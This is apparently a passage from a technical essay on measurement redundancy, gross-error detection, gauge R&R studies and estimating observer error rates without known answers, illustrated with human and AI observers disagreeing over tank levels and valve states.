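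Engineering designs contain many such relations. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), AI agents drafted a preliminary design for an ammonia plant. Programs then checked the files against one another, for instance by confirming that every instrument on a drawing also appeared in the instrument list, and reported the file and line of each failure. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the design, the checks found those that their rules covered and missed the rest. Passing the checks therefore shows only that a design is consistent in the ways someone thought to test, and Schweidtmann's workflow still requires a responsible engineer to approve it.

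Limits are easier to check than balances because they need no second record. A report of 1.2 m of oil in a one-metre vessel is wrong whatever the other instruments show, and so is a report of negative stock or of a delivery that arrived before it was sent. But limits catch only extreme errors. They can't show whether a level is 0.54 m or 0.50 m, because both are possible.

### Facts that no equation connects

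Many disagreements between people and AI systems concern facts that do not appear in any balance equation. A radiologist and a model may disagree about whether a mark on a chest scan is a tumour, and no conservation law links that mark to the rest of the image. A laboratory can confirm that its counts of the different white blood cells add up to the total, but putting a cell in the wrong category does not change the sum. Even in a chemical plant, some measurements have no redundancy. Reconciliation leaves these readings unchanged and the measurement test does not apply to them, so an error can last until someone checks the instrument another way.

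*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) argues that correcting a reading always requires evidence from outside its own channel, and that without process equations this evidence has to come from other live measurements. For example, if a temperature and a pressure have risen and fallen together for years, one can be used to roughly estimate the other. Such a relation is weaker evidence than a conservation law because it is learned from past data and may fail when a plant enters conditions that nobody has seen before, where mass balances would still hold. The machine-learning model on the Norwegian field failed in this way.

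## How much redundancy it takes to name the source of an error

In the ammonia plant, the balances showed that something was wrong with the hydrogen flows, but not which of two meters was at fault. Noticing an error, locating it and correcting it are separate abilities, and a plant may have one without the others.

Surveyors build this separation into their checks for blunders in measured heights and distances. *DIA-datasnooping and identifiability* (Zaminpardaz and Teunissen, 2018) describes the procedure as detection, identification and adaptation. The surveyor first tests whether all the measurements fit together. If they don't, the surveyor looks for the measurement whose error would best explain the misfit and recalculates the result without it. If no single measurement stands out, the surveyor declares the result unavailable.

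Any error that can be located can also be detected, but some errors can be detected without being located. *Robust Power System State Estimation for the Nonlinear AC Flow Model* (2012), a paper on electricity grids, sets a demanding standard for identifying bad data: if there were no ordinary noise, the operator must be able to recover both the errors and the grid's true state exactly.

Locating an error does not guarantee that anyone can correct it. An operator may recognise a stuck sensor from its frozen reading but be unable to calculate the true value, because nothing else depends on it. Part of a result can also sometimes be recovered without locating the error. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen describe a surveyor who calculates a position from its distances to four known points, one due north and one due south. If a test narrows the error to the other two distances, it may not show which is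 wrong. The surveyor can drop both and still calculate the north–south coordinate, though not the east–west one.

### Observability and redundancy

*Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control* (Stanley, 1982) informally defines two terms that Stanley and Mah had developed formally the year before. A variable is observable if an engineer can estimate it from the available measurements and the process model. A measurement is redundant if its variable would stay observable without it. Both properties depend on the plant's instruments and the equations in its process model, not on the statistical method.

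Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, simulate a small plant with six streams. Fresh feed (stream 1) joins a recycled stream (2), and the mixture flows through streams 3 and 4. A splitter then sends part of it out as product (5) and returns the rest (6), which becomes stream 2. Only streams 1, 2 and 5 have meters. In steady operation the feed must equal the product, so the readings from meters 1 and 5 can be checked against each other, but there is no way to check meter 2. Reconciliation reduced the error in stream 5 by 52% and in stream 1 by 13%, but left the error in stream 2 unchanged.

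Greg Stanley and Associates summarise a rule, found by Stanley and Mah, that reveals this weak point, which counting meters and equations would miss. The engineer traces closed loops through the pipes, ignoring the direction of flow and treating everything outside the plant as one more unit. The flows in a loop with no meter are unobservable, and if a loop has exactly one meter, that meter is not redundant. Streams 2, 3, 4 and 6 form a loop whose only meter is meter 2, so meter 2 is not redundant.

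An extra tonne an hour circulating around a loop shows why the rule works. It enters and leaves every unit at the same rate, so it disturbs no balance. If the loop has no meter, an engineer cannot detect the extra flow. If it has one, only that meter's reading changes, so the engineer cannot tell real circulation from a meter that reads one tonne an hour too high.

The same argument covers loops with more meters. On a loop with two, real circulation would change both readings, so a change in only one shows that something is wrong. But the readings look the same whether one meter reads too high or circulation has increased and the other meter reads too low. With three meters, the two good ones still agree, which identifies the faulty one.

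| Fewest meters on any loop through a stream | What an engineer can do with the balances |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot calculate the flow |
| 1 | Can calculate the flow but not check it |
| 2 | Can notice an error but not tell which of two meters made it |
| 3 or more | Can name a single faulty meter, if its error is large enough |

Power engineers use a similar classification. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) defines a critical group as a set of meters whose loss would make the state of the grid impossible to calculate, although the state could still be calculated if only some of them were lost. When a single meter is critical, an engineer cannot tell from the other data whether it is faulty. If a critical pair contains an error, the engineer can detect it but cannot tell which meter is faulty.

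Redundancy can also disappear while every instrument keeps working. Stanley describes a heat exchanger in which a hot stream warms a cold one, with a flow meter on each side. While heat passes between the streams, the energy balance links the two flows, so each meter can be checked against the other. When no heat passes, the energy balance no longer depends on the flows, and an engineer can't verify either meter.

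### Two measurements that no test can separate

Tamhane and Mah prove a general version of the two-meter result, their Proposition 3. It uses the balance matrix B, after the engineer has eliminated any unmetered flows. Write bᵢ for the column of B that belongs to measurement i, w for the imbalances and S for the inverse of their covariance matrix. Apart from its sign, the measurement statistic is

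zᵢ = bᵢᵀ S w / √(bᵢᵀ S bᵢ)

Suppose another measurement j enters every equation in proportion to i, so that bⱼ = ρbᵢ for some nonzero number ρ. Replacing bᵢ with ρbᵢ multiplies the numerator by ρ and the denominator by the absolute value of ρ. The two statistics therefore always have the same absolute value, regardless of the meters' readings or precision. Tamhane and Mah also prove that if the columns are not proportional, the absolute values will sometimes differ.

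If two meters have proportional columns, an error in one produces exactly the same pattern of imbalances as a suitable error in the other. The two hydrogen meters had this problem. Their columns became proportional only after the elimination, so an engineer who looked only at the original equations would have missed it.

The simplest case is a human and an AI reading the same tank level. The human's value minus the AI's must equal zero, and this single equation gives the columns +1 and −1. Suppose the human reads 0.50 m and the AI reads 0.56 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. Their 0.06 m difference has a standard deviation of about 0.014 m, so both statistics have a size of 4.24. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, but because the statistics are equal in size, there is no basis in the test for blaming one observer over the other.

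Unequal precision does not show which reading is wrong. If the human's standard deviation were 0.03 m, reconciliation would move the human's reading by 5.4 cm and the AI's by 0.6 cm, yet both statistics would be 1.90. A very precise observer may still make frequent blunders, and Stanley warns against the popular belief that the size of an adjustment reveals the source of an error.

Zaminpardaz and Teunissen recommend measuring both suspect quantities again or, if that is impossible, declaring that there is no solution. They advise against picking one suspect and correcting for it, because the result stays biased if the choice is wrong. In the tank example, measuring again would probably expose a momentary slip by either observer, but not a gauge that is always 6 cm out.

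### A third estimate of the tank level

Now suppose the flow meters and an earlier level together predict a level of 0.51 m, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The global statistic is 18.9, above the limit of 5.99, so the three sources clearly conflict. When the engineer removes one source, as in the four-stream example, the statistic is the squared difference between the other two, divided by the sum of their variances.

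| Source removed | Difference between the other two | Sum of their variances | χ² (limit 3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01 | 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005 | 0.0001 / 0.0005 = 0.2 |
| Human | 0.56 − 0.51 = 0.05 | 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005 | 0.0025 / 0.0005 = 5.0 |
| Flow balance | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 | 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 | 0.0036 / 0.0002 = 18.0 |

Agreement returns only when the AI's reading is removed. The measurement test is less clear because it flags both the AI and the human. It gives 4.32 for the AI, 3.73 for the human and 0.94 for the balance, against a limit of 2.39. The human's value exceeds the limit because the AI's high reading pulled the reconciled level up to 0.528 m.

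The evidence against the AI is good but not overwhelming. The odds that the AI made the gross error are e^((5.0 − 0.2)/2), or about 11 to 1, if exactly one of the two observers made one, both were equally likely to do so, and all sizes of error were equally likely. If past checks showed that this operator misreads gauges ten times as often as the AI, the odds would be almost even.

With a slightly weaker third estimate, the test would not identify which reading is wrong. If the standard deviation is 0.025 m instead of 0.02 m, removing the AI's reading leaves a statistic of 0.14 and removing the human's leaves 3.4. Both are below the limit of 3.84, so either removal restores agreement. The same happens if the balance is as precise as before but predicts 0.52 m, which gives 0.8 and 3.2. However, the limit is only a convention, and values below it can still be evidence about which reading is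 wrong. With the less precise balance, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against the AI.

Suppose the AI reads 6 cm too high and the engineer always blames the source whose removal leaves the smallest statistic. The global test would detect the error about 98% of the time. The engineer would correctly blame the AI about 90% of the time and wrongly blame the human about 8% of the time. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen (2023), in *Detection-only versus detection and identification of model misspecifications*, note that people commonly judge such tests by the smallest error the tests can detect. That measure can overstate how well a test identifies the source of an error.

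The balance also has to be independent of both observers. Flow meters show only how much the level has changed, so the prediction needs a starting level. If the AI supplied that level and had been reading 6 cm too high all along, the prediction would also be 6 cm too high and would appear to confirm the AI's reading. An operator could avoid this by measuring the starting level with a dipstick.

Han, Shah and colleagues quote an industrial engineer who found maintaining tank balances "a struggle even at the best of times". But their analysis of records from the caustic tanks at a pulp and paper company correctly identified sensor calibration errors, even though the plant had few spare instruments.

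### Voting and satellite navigation

Some safety systems use three sensors and shut a process down when at least two of them pass a limit. With this two-out-of-three voting, a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown by reading high nor prevent one by reading low, even if nobody has identified which sensor is faulty. But if a technician takes the faulty sensor out of service and the remaining two disagree, the operator cannot tell from their readings which one is wrong. The protection also depends on the sensors failing independently, because two that share a fault will outvote the good one.

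Stanley used a majority vote to detect when a tower at an Exxon chemical plant was down, because its flow meters did not always read zero during a shutdown. Stanley thought operators would tend to forget to record shutdowns or resent the extra work, so the computer compared several key measurements with their normal ranges and counted each one outside its range as a vote that the tower was down.

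Voting is simple because it ignores how far each reading is from the limit, but this can be a serious drawback. Suppose the tank had an alarm limit of 0.505 m. The AI's reading of 0.56 m and the balance's reading of 0.51 m would outvote the human's reading of 0.50 m and raise the alarm. The balance's reading would decide the vote even though it is only 5 mm above the limit, a quarter of the balance's standard deviation, and much closer to the human's reading than to the AI's.

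Satellite navigation receivers use a consistency test closer to the one for the tank. A receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and its clock error. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, the US aviation regulator's guidance for pilots, detecting a fault takes at least five satellites, and excluding the faulty satellite while continuing to navigate takes six. An altimeter that measures air pressure can replace one satellite in either case.

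Proposition 3 explains why identifying the source of an error takes one more satellite than detecting the error. Five satellites leave one spare equation. In a single equation, each satellite's column is one number, and single numbers are always proportional, so all five satellites get statistics of the same size. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) likewise explains that five satellites may reveal a large error without identifying its source. Six satellites leave two spare equations, which usually give each satellite a different pattern of errors.

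Even six satellites are not always enough to identify the faulty one. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen construct a case in which the directions from the receiver to four of the satellites lie on the surface of a cone. The test then cannot distinguish an error in the fifth satellite from one in the sixth. The engineer needs a minimum number of measurements to name a fault, but success also depends on how the equations connect them.

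The FAA states that at least five of the 24 GPS satellites should always be in view. Five are enough to detect a fault, but excluding the faulty satellite takes a sixth or an altimeter. Pilots receive one warning when too few satellites are in view to run the check and a different one when the check finds an inconsistency. In the first case the position may be good, but the pilot has no assurance of it. An overseer of an AI agent would benefit from the same distinction between a reading that failed a check and one that nobody could check.

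### Readings at one moment and readings over time

An engineer can also compare readings taken at different times. Greg Stanley and Associates call this temporal redundancy. It reveals different faults from what they call spatial redundancy, which comes from equations linking different measurements in the same period.

| Fault | One sensor's readings over time | Other sensors and balances at one moment |
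|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Scatter falls almost to zero | No conflict until the true value moves away |
| Constant bias | No sign, except a jump if it began suddenly | A steady disagreement |
| Drift | A slow trend that may look like a real change | A disagreement that grows |

A frozen reading is strong evidence that an electronic transmitter is faulty if its readings normally scatter. It is weaker evidence when an operator reads a tube gauge to the nearest centimetre, because a steady level gives the same number every time. An automatic controller can provide further evidence, because if the sensor sticks at a reading away from the controller's target, the controller usually keeps moving the valve until it is fully open or closed. Greg Stanley and Associates note that a stuck valve can cause the same behaviour, but the sensor then still shows its normal scatter.

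Repeated readings reveal very little about a constant bias. A hundred pairs of readings would show precisely how much the human and the AI differ, but not which of them is right. Stanley points out that smoothing the data is useless against slow errors such as those caused by a sticking float in a large tank.

Combining both kinds of redundancy is particularly useful for detecting drift. If an observer's readings change by more or less than the flow meters imply, that observer is suspect. This comparison uses only changes in the readings, so a constant offset cancels out. Even a balance that starts from the AI's own reading can therefore show that the AI has begun to drift, but not that it was wrong from the start.

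There are rarely enough equations to solve for every instrument's bias. Two meters on one pipe would have four unknowns, two true flows and two biases, but the engineer has only three equations, one from each reading and one from the balance. Stanley instead estimates one slowly changing error for each balance, which shows how far apart the two meters usually are but not which is biased. If one meter fails, the controller can continue on the other without a sudden jump. The estimated flow may be biased, which is acceptable if the controller only needs to follow changes.

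### Where one more measurement helps most

In the six-stream plant, the value of an extra meter depends heavily on where the engineer puts it.

| Extra meter | Faulty meters an engineer could name | Errors noticed but not located | Errors that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Meters 1 and 5 | Meter 2 |
| Second meter on stream 1 | Both meters on stream 1, and meter 5 | None | Meter 2 |
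| On stream 6 | None | Meters 1, 2, 5 and 6 | None |
| On stream 3 | Meters 1 and 5 | Meters 2 and 3 | None |

The table assumes that only one meter is faulty and that its error is large. Stream 3 is probably the best place for a meter because it is part of both the loop that carries feed through to product and the recycle loop. With meters on streams 3 and 6, every loop has at least three meters, and an engineer could identify any single faulty meter. Stream 4 would still have no meter.

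No one could draw up such a table by hand for a national electricity grid. Sou and colleagues give methods for finding the smallest critical group that contains any chosen meter. One searches for the way to cut the grid in two that has the fewest meters on and around the cut lines, because without those meters an operator could not relate one half of the grid to the other. Engineers can add meters to the smallest groups, or start from a fully metered design and remove the meters that contribute least.

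A measurement that appears in several equations is usually easier to check. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen consider two surveying circuits that share one measurement and have ten more each. The measured height differences in each circuit should add up to zero. An error in the shared measurement upsets both sums, while an error in any other measurement upsets only one, and the surveyor cannot tell which of the ten in that circuit caused it. Errors are always easiest to detect in the shared measurement, although a small error there can be harder to identify than one elsewhere.

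If an AI agent fills in a table of spending and its overseer knows the correct total for every row and column from another source, the overseer can locate a single wrong entry. One row and one column will be off by the same amount, and the error is where they cross. With row totals alone, the overseer would know only which row to search.

For the disputed tank level, improving the third estimate would help most. In the earlier calculation, the engineer wrongly blamed the human about 8% of the time. Removing all random error from both observers' readings, but leaving the AI's 6 cm bias, would reduce that only to about 7%. Halving the standard deviation of the flow balance, from 0.02 m to 0.01 m, would reduce it to less than 1%.

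## Separating the observer's mistake from the instrument's fault

Even good evidence that the AI's tank reading is wrong does not show whether the AI misread a working transmitter or correctly read a faulty one, and the two problems need different repairs. How much a disagreement reveals about the cause depends on whether the two observers share an instrument.

Suppose the human and the AI look at the same recorded signal from the transmitter. Write T for the true level, g for the transmitter's error, h for the human's error and a for the AI's. Leaving out random error:

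Human's reading = T + g + h

AI's reading = T + g + a

Difference = a − h

Any error in the transmitter affects both readings equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. If the readings differ by 6 cm, one of the observers has made a mistake, or something between the recording and an observer has gone wrong, such as a screen set to the wrong scale. This is usually easy to settle, because the recording still exists and someone else can read it. But agreement between the observers is no evidence that the transmitter works. At Texas City, an AI reading the same level signal as the board operator would have agreed that the tower was in no danger.

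When the observers use separate instruments, as in the separator, their agreement is stronger evidence, because both readings would have to be off by the same amount for them to agree on a wrong value. But a disagreement is harder to explain, because each reading mixes the observer's error with the instrument's.

### Crossing the readings

The remedy is to have each observer read each instrument, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each of the four readings is then a sum:

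reading = true value + observer error + instrument error + pair error

The pair error affects only one observer's use of one instrument. Suppose the dispute began when the human read 0.50 m on the tube and the AI read 0.56 m from the transmitter. The human now reads the transmitter's own display, and the AI reads the tube through a camera. If both observers get 0.50 m from the tube and 0.56 m from the transmitter, one of the instruments is at fault:

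| | Tube gauge | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| AI | 0.50 | 0.56 |

If each observer instead gets the same value from both instruments, one of the observers is at fault:

| | Tube gauge | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI | 0.56 | 0.56 |

It is also possible that only the AI's reading of the transmitter is out of line:

| | Tube gauge | Transmitter |
|---|---|---|
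| Human | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Here the AI reads the tube correctly and the transmitter's display is correct, so the fault is probably in the connection between them, such as a corrupted data feed. The original two readings are the same in all three tables, so only the two new ones distinguish the cases.

An engineer can check for a pair error by adding the human's tube reading to the AI's transmitter reading and subtracting the other two readings. The result is zero in the first two tables and 0.06 m in the third. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the result has a standard deviation of 0.02 m, so 0.06 m is three standard deviations from zero. Averaging four independent readings for each pair would halve the result's standard deviation.

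This check should come before any comparison of averages. In the third table, the AI's average is 3 cm above the human's, and the transmitter's average is 3 cm above the tube's. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the AI and the transmitter were both slightly inaccurate, when both are fine and the feed is broken.

The four readings have to be close together in time because the level changes. Neither observer should know the other's values, since a person who has just seen 0.56 m on a screen may well read 0.56 m on the tube.

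### What crossing leaves undetermined

Only the third table identifies the source of the error, and only if we assume there is just one fault. The first table doesn't show which instrument is wrong, and the second doesn't show which observer is wrong, just as the balances could not distinguish between two meters on one loop.

The four readings show only differences between observers and between instruments, so someone has to measure the level with a trusted reference, such as a dipstick. Even then, two observers who both read 2 cm too high on accurate instruments would produce the same table as two accurate observers whose instruments both read 2 cm too high. To tell these cases apart, the engineer can show one observer a picture of a gauge whose pointer position is known, which tests the observer without the instrument.

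### Gauge studies

Manufacturers use crossed readings to test a measurement system before they rely on it. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) describes a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several operators each measure a sample of parts several times. Repeatability is the variation when one operator measures the same part again with the same gauge. Reproducibility is the variation between operators. SAS's *Terminology* allows an "operator" to be any condition that affects the measurement, so an AI could be one of the operators.

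SAS's *Average and Range Method* includes a worked example on gasket thickness. Repeatability accounts for a spread of 0.1747 mm and reproducibility for 0.1570 mm, where the spread is the width that should contain 99% of readings. Spreads combine by their squares, so the whole measurement system has a spread of √(0.1747² + 0.1570²) = 0.2349 mm. That is about a quarter of the total spread, which comes mostly from real differences between gaskets. But the specification only allows thicknesses from 0.6 to 1.0 mm, so the spread from measurement error is more than half the width of the permitted range.

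A study with a single gauge can't reveal that the gauge reads too high for everyone. 1factory's *Gage R&R (Repeatability & Reproducibility)*, a vendor's guide, therefore tells engineers to calibrate the gauge against a known block first. One block may not be enough, because in the guide's example the gauge is off by 0.0001 inches on a one-inch block and by 0.00045 inches on a two-inch block.

Medicine uses similar study designs. In *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis*, cytopathologists, who diagnose disease from cells, read the same cases on a digital scan and under a light microscope. A reader's two diagnoses agreed in 154 of 172 comparisons (89.5%). The remaining 10.5% can't all be blamed on the scanner, because the same person may give two different diagnoses with the same microscope. Without the cases on which the microscope diagnoses differed, agreement between digital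 and microscope diagnoses was 95.1%, which suggests that difficult cases caused much of the disagreement.

When the observer is a language model, the study should vary the prompt as well. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) broke down rating errors much as a gauge study does and found that expert humans' errors were concentrated on the items being rated. Those items accounted for only 15% of the language models' error. The models' errors were spread over combinations that involved the particular model and prompt, so a result obtained with one prompt may not hold for another.

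### Estimating error rates without the answers

Sums of errors don't work for categories. A valve is open or closed, and a value halfway between the two means nothing. An observer instead has an error table, which lists how often the observer reports each possible category for each true category. Someone could fill in the table by counting if they knew the true categories, or work out the probable true category of each case if they knew the tables, but usually nobody knows either.

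Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together, with patient records as their application. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Guess how common each category is and how reliable each observer is.
2. For each case, take each possible category in turn. Multiply its frequency by the probability that each observer would have reported what they did if that category were the true one. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
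3. Recalculate the frequencies and the error tables by counting. A case with an 80% probability of being "open" counts as 0.8 of an open case and 0.2 of a closed one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop improving.

Each round makes the observed reports at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", although it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

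Suppose a technician and two AI models look at the same 1,000 photographs of valves. Half the valves are open, and the observers are equally likely to err in either direction. The calculation starts from an assumed accuracy of 80% for each observer.

| Pattern of reports | Photographs | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Same chance, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 570 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
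| Technician disagrees with both AIs | 250 | 80% | 97% |
| First AI disagrees with the other two | 90 | 80% | 70% |
| Second AI disagrees with the other two | 90 | 80% | 70% |

When the technician is outvoted, the first-round figure compares 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, for the AIs being right, with 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, for the technician being right. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the AIs have an 80% chance of being right. Counting with these weights raises the estimated accuracy of each AI to 85% and lowers the technician's to 76%. Another round gives 88% and 72%, and the estimates eventually settle at 90% and 70%.

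The method never overrules the majority in this example, but it does show which majority readings are more likely to be wrong. The majority should be wrong on about 54 of the 180 photographs where one AI is the lone dissenter, but on only about seven of the 250 where the technician is.

*Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI models that labelled images and videos, with no humans among the observers. The method was more accurate than a majority vote on all four datasets. The gain ranged from 1.4 percentage points on videos of human activities, where the majority was already right 92.4% of the time, to 5.8 points on photographs of food.

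### Two observers and two populations

When a dispute involves only one human and one AI, the method has more unknowns than independent numbers to estimate them from. Two observers who each report "positive" or "negative" can produce four combinations. The shares of cases in these combinations must add up to 1, so only three of them are independent. The five unknowns are the true share of positive cases and each observer's false positive and false negative rates.

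Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations in which the condition is not equally common. If the error rates are the same in both, the second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its share of positive cases, which makes six numbers for six unknowns. With three observers, as in the valve example, one population is enough because the eight combinations give seven numbers for seven unknowns.

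In population g, let θ be the true share of positive cases, α₁ and α₂ the two false positive rates, and β₁ and β₂ the two false negative rates. The expected share of cases in which both tests are positive is

θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

and the other three combinations have similar formulas. Swapping the meanings of "diseased" and "healthy" produces a second solution that fits equally well, so the analyst must also assume that at least one of the tests is better than chance.

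Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and at a sanatorium in Missouri.

| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

The method estimates that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those at the sanatorium had the disease. It estimates false positive rates of 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The sanatorium study also tested 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these cases and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the estimated false negative rates. The cultures provide no such check on the false positive rates.

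An analyst who took the Mantoux test as the truth would have concluded that the Tine test missed 22% of cases in the school district, because four of the 18 people with a positive Mantoux test had a negative Tine test. But the estimated Mantoux error rate implies between three and four false positives among the healthy people there, enough to account for nearly all of the discrepancy. Hui and Walter note that, for the same reason, computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat the physician's diagnosis as correct.

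An overseer could try the same approach with two parts of a plant, one where most valves are open and one where most are closed. The two parts would need similar lighting and cameras, or the error rates would differ between them.

### When errors coincide

Both methods assume conditional independence, which means that once the true category is known, a mistake by one observer makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less safe in their own example, because both tests rely on a skin reaction, and a person who reacts weakly might test negative on both.

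The valve photographs show how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose the technician was right about all 1,000. Each AI was then right about 660, and both were wrong about the same 250. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about only around 116. These figures produce exactly the counts in the table, yet the method estimates that the AIs are right 90% of the time and the technician 70%. More photographs of the same kind would only make that estimate look more precise.

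This worry is realistic when the models share training data. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can spot invented citations. In that test, a majority vote of three models was right about only 17 of 52 genuine papers that had earlier been mislabeled.

Knowing each observer's error rates is not enough to prevent the problem. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three observers in which a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, despite using the correct error rates. They also consider a large group of AI judges whose votes tend to cluster when the answer is yes and to scatter when it is no. Each judge votes yes half the time in either case, so a method that treats the votes as independent cannot use them to tell the two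 cases apart, however many judges there are. A method that measures the clustering is almost always right once the group is large enough.

Observers with nothing in common can also make the same mistakes if some cases are harder than others. Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares that model with GLAD, which gives each case a difficulty and each observer a single level of ability. However, GLAD assumes symmetric errors, so it can't represent an observer who misses many open valves but rarely misses a closed one.

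A single difficulty score may not suit a group of humans and AIs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had humans and language models rate summaries and found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between the summaries that each group found hard. The models had more trouble judging consistency, while the humans had more trouble judging coherence. This is fairly good news for an overseer, because a human and an AI who struggle with different cases are less likely to both be wrong about the same case.

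Without assumptions about how errors coincide, the reports no longer determine the error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that analysts can then obtain only a range for quantities such as the share of positive cases, and that even this range requires bounds on the error rates from an outside check.

The Hui–Walter method has also failed on machine classifiers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) trained two classifiers to predict people's incomes from different columns of a dataset, and used 10,771 women and 21,790 men as the two populations. None of the intervals for the four error rates contained the actual value. Either assumption could have been false, since the classifiers may have misclassified the same unusual people, and their error rates may have differed between women and men.

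### Humans and AI systems in the same model

The most direct attempt to put both kinds of observer on one scale uses a sum much like the one for the tank. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, worked with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. Nine language models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated up to 5,990 of the comments on the same questions. The statistical model predicts the odds that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one:

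log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold of the answer

A "severe" rater here needs more convincing before calling something hateful. As with the tank, the ratings determine only differences, so to compare a scale built from the AI ratings with one built from the human ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol had to align the two on one question, about the comment's sentiment. The scales then ranked the comments very similarly, with a correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the AI scale, so the models needed more convincing than people did before they answered yes.

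Agreement among the models was a poor guide to whether the questions worked. On the violence question, the nine models agreed well (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their use of the five answers did not follow the intended order from mild to severe.

Pooling human and AI reports can improve on either alone when their strengths differ. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), the best method for combining crowd workers' labels was right 81.5% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 83.6%. Combining the crowd's labels with GPT-4's reached 87.5% with one method and 87.0% with another, but the other six methods tested did no better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and crowd labels might add less to a current one.

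Even when the combined answer is good, its stated confidence may be inaccurate. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) used 800 pairs of short texts, with ten people judging whether the second text in each pair followed from the first. They also collected answers from language models and kept the two groups separate. Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident with both groups. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6.8 percentage points for the humans and 8.9 for the language models. Using the share of votes as the confidence was underconfident for the humans, with a gap of 16.9 points, but the gap for the models was only 1.5. An overseer should therefore treat a figure such as the 97% in the valve example with some suspicion.

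### Planting cases with known answers

Mixing in cases with known answers is a more dependable way to learn an observer's error rates. The observer shouldn't be able to tell which cases these are. In Dawid and Skene's method, the analyst can fix the category of a planted case in every round, so it always counts towards the correct row of the error table.

Some studies use known cases only to set the starting values for estimating error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial error tables for two language models. With only two observers and one population, many different sets of error rates fit the reports equally well. The final estimates therefore depend heavily on those 400 labels and on the study's assumption that the models are more often right than wrong.

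*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes how an overseer can weigh a single disagreement by combining a human's error table with an AI's stated probability. Suppose the AI gives a 70% probability that a valve is open, and the human reports that it is closed. In planted cases, this person reported "closed" for 90% of closed valves and 20% of open ones. The overseer compares 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for open with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for closed, so the probability that the valve is open is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 34%. This again assumes independent errors, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the AI's 70%.

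Knowing the human's error rates also makes it possible to assess the AI more fairly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that comparing the AI with imperfect human labels, without a correction, measures its agreement with the human and not its correctness. Suppose the AI reports 100 valves as open and the human confirms 80 of them. If the human reports "open" for 90% of open valves and 10% of closed ones, and x of the 100 are really open, then 0.9x + 0.1(100 − x) = 80. The solution is x = 87.5, so the AI was right more often than the 80% implied by the human's check.

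The correct answers to planted cases must come from outside the group of observers. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, seven reviewers and an AI looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity, and the reviewers' majority verdict was treated as the truth. The full panel found eight cases, and the AI detected 87.5% of them. Leaving out one reviewer reduced the number of "true" cases to three and raised the AI's score to 100%. Leaving out a different reviewer lowered the score to 75%, although the AI's reports had not changed.

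A few planted cases are only weak evidence that an observer is reliable. An observer who gets 20 out of 20 right could still have an error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row.

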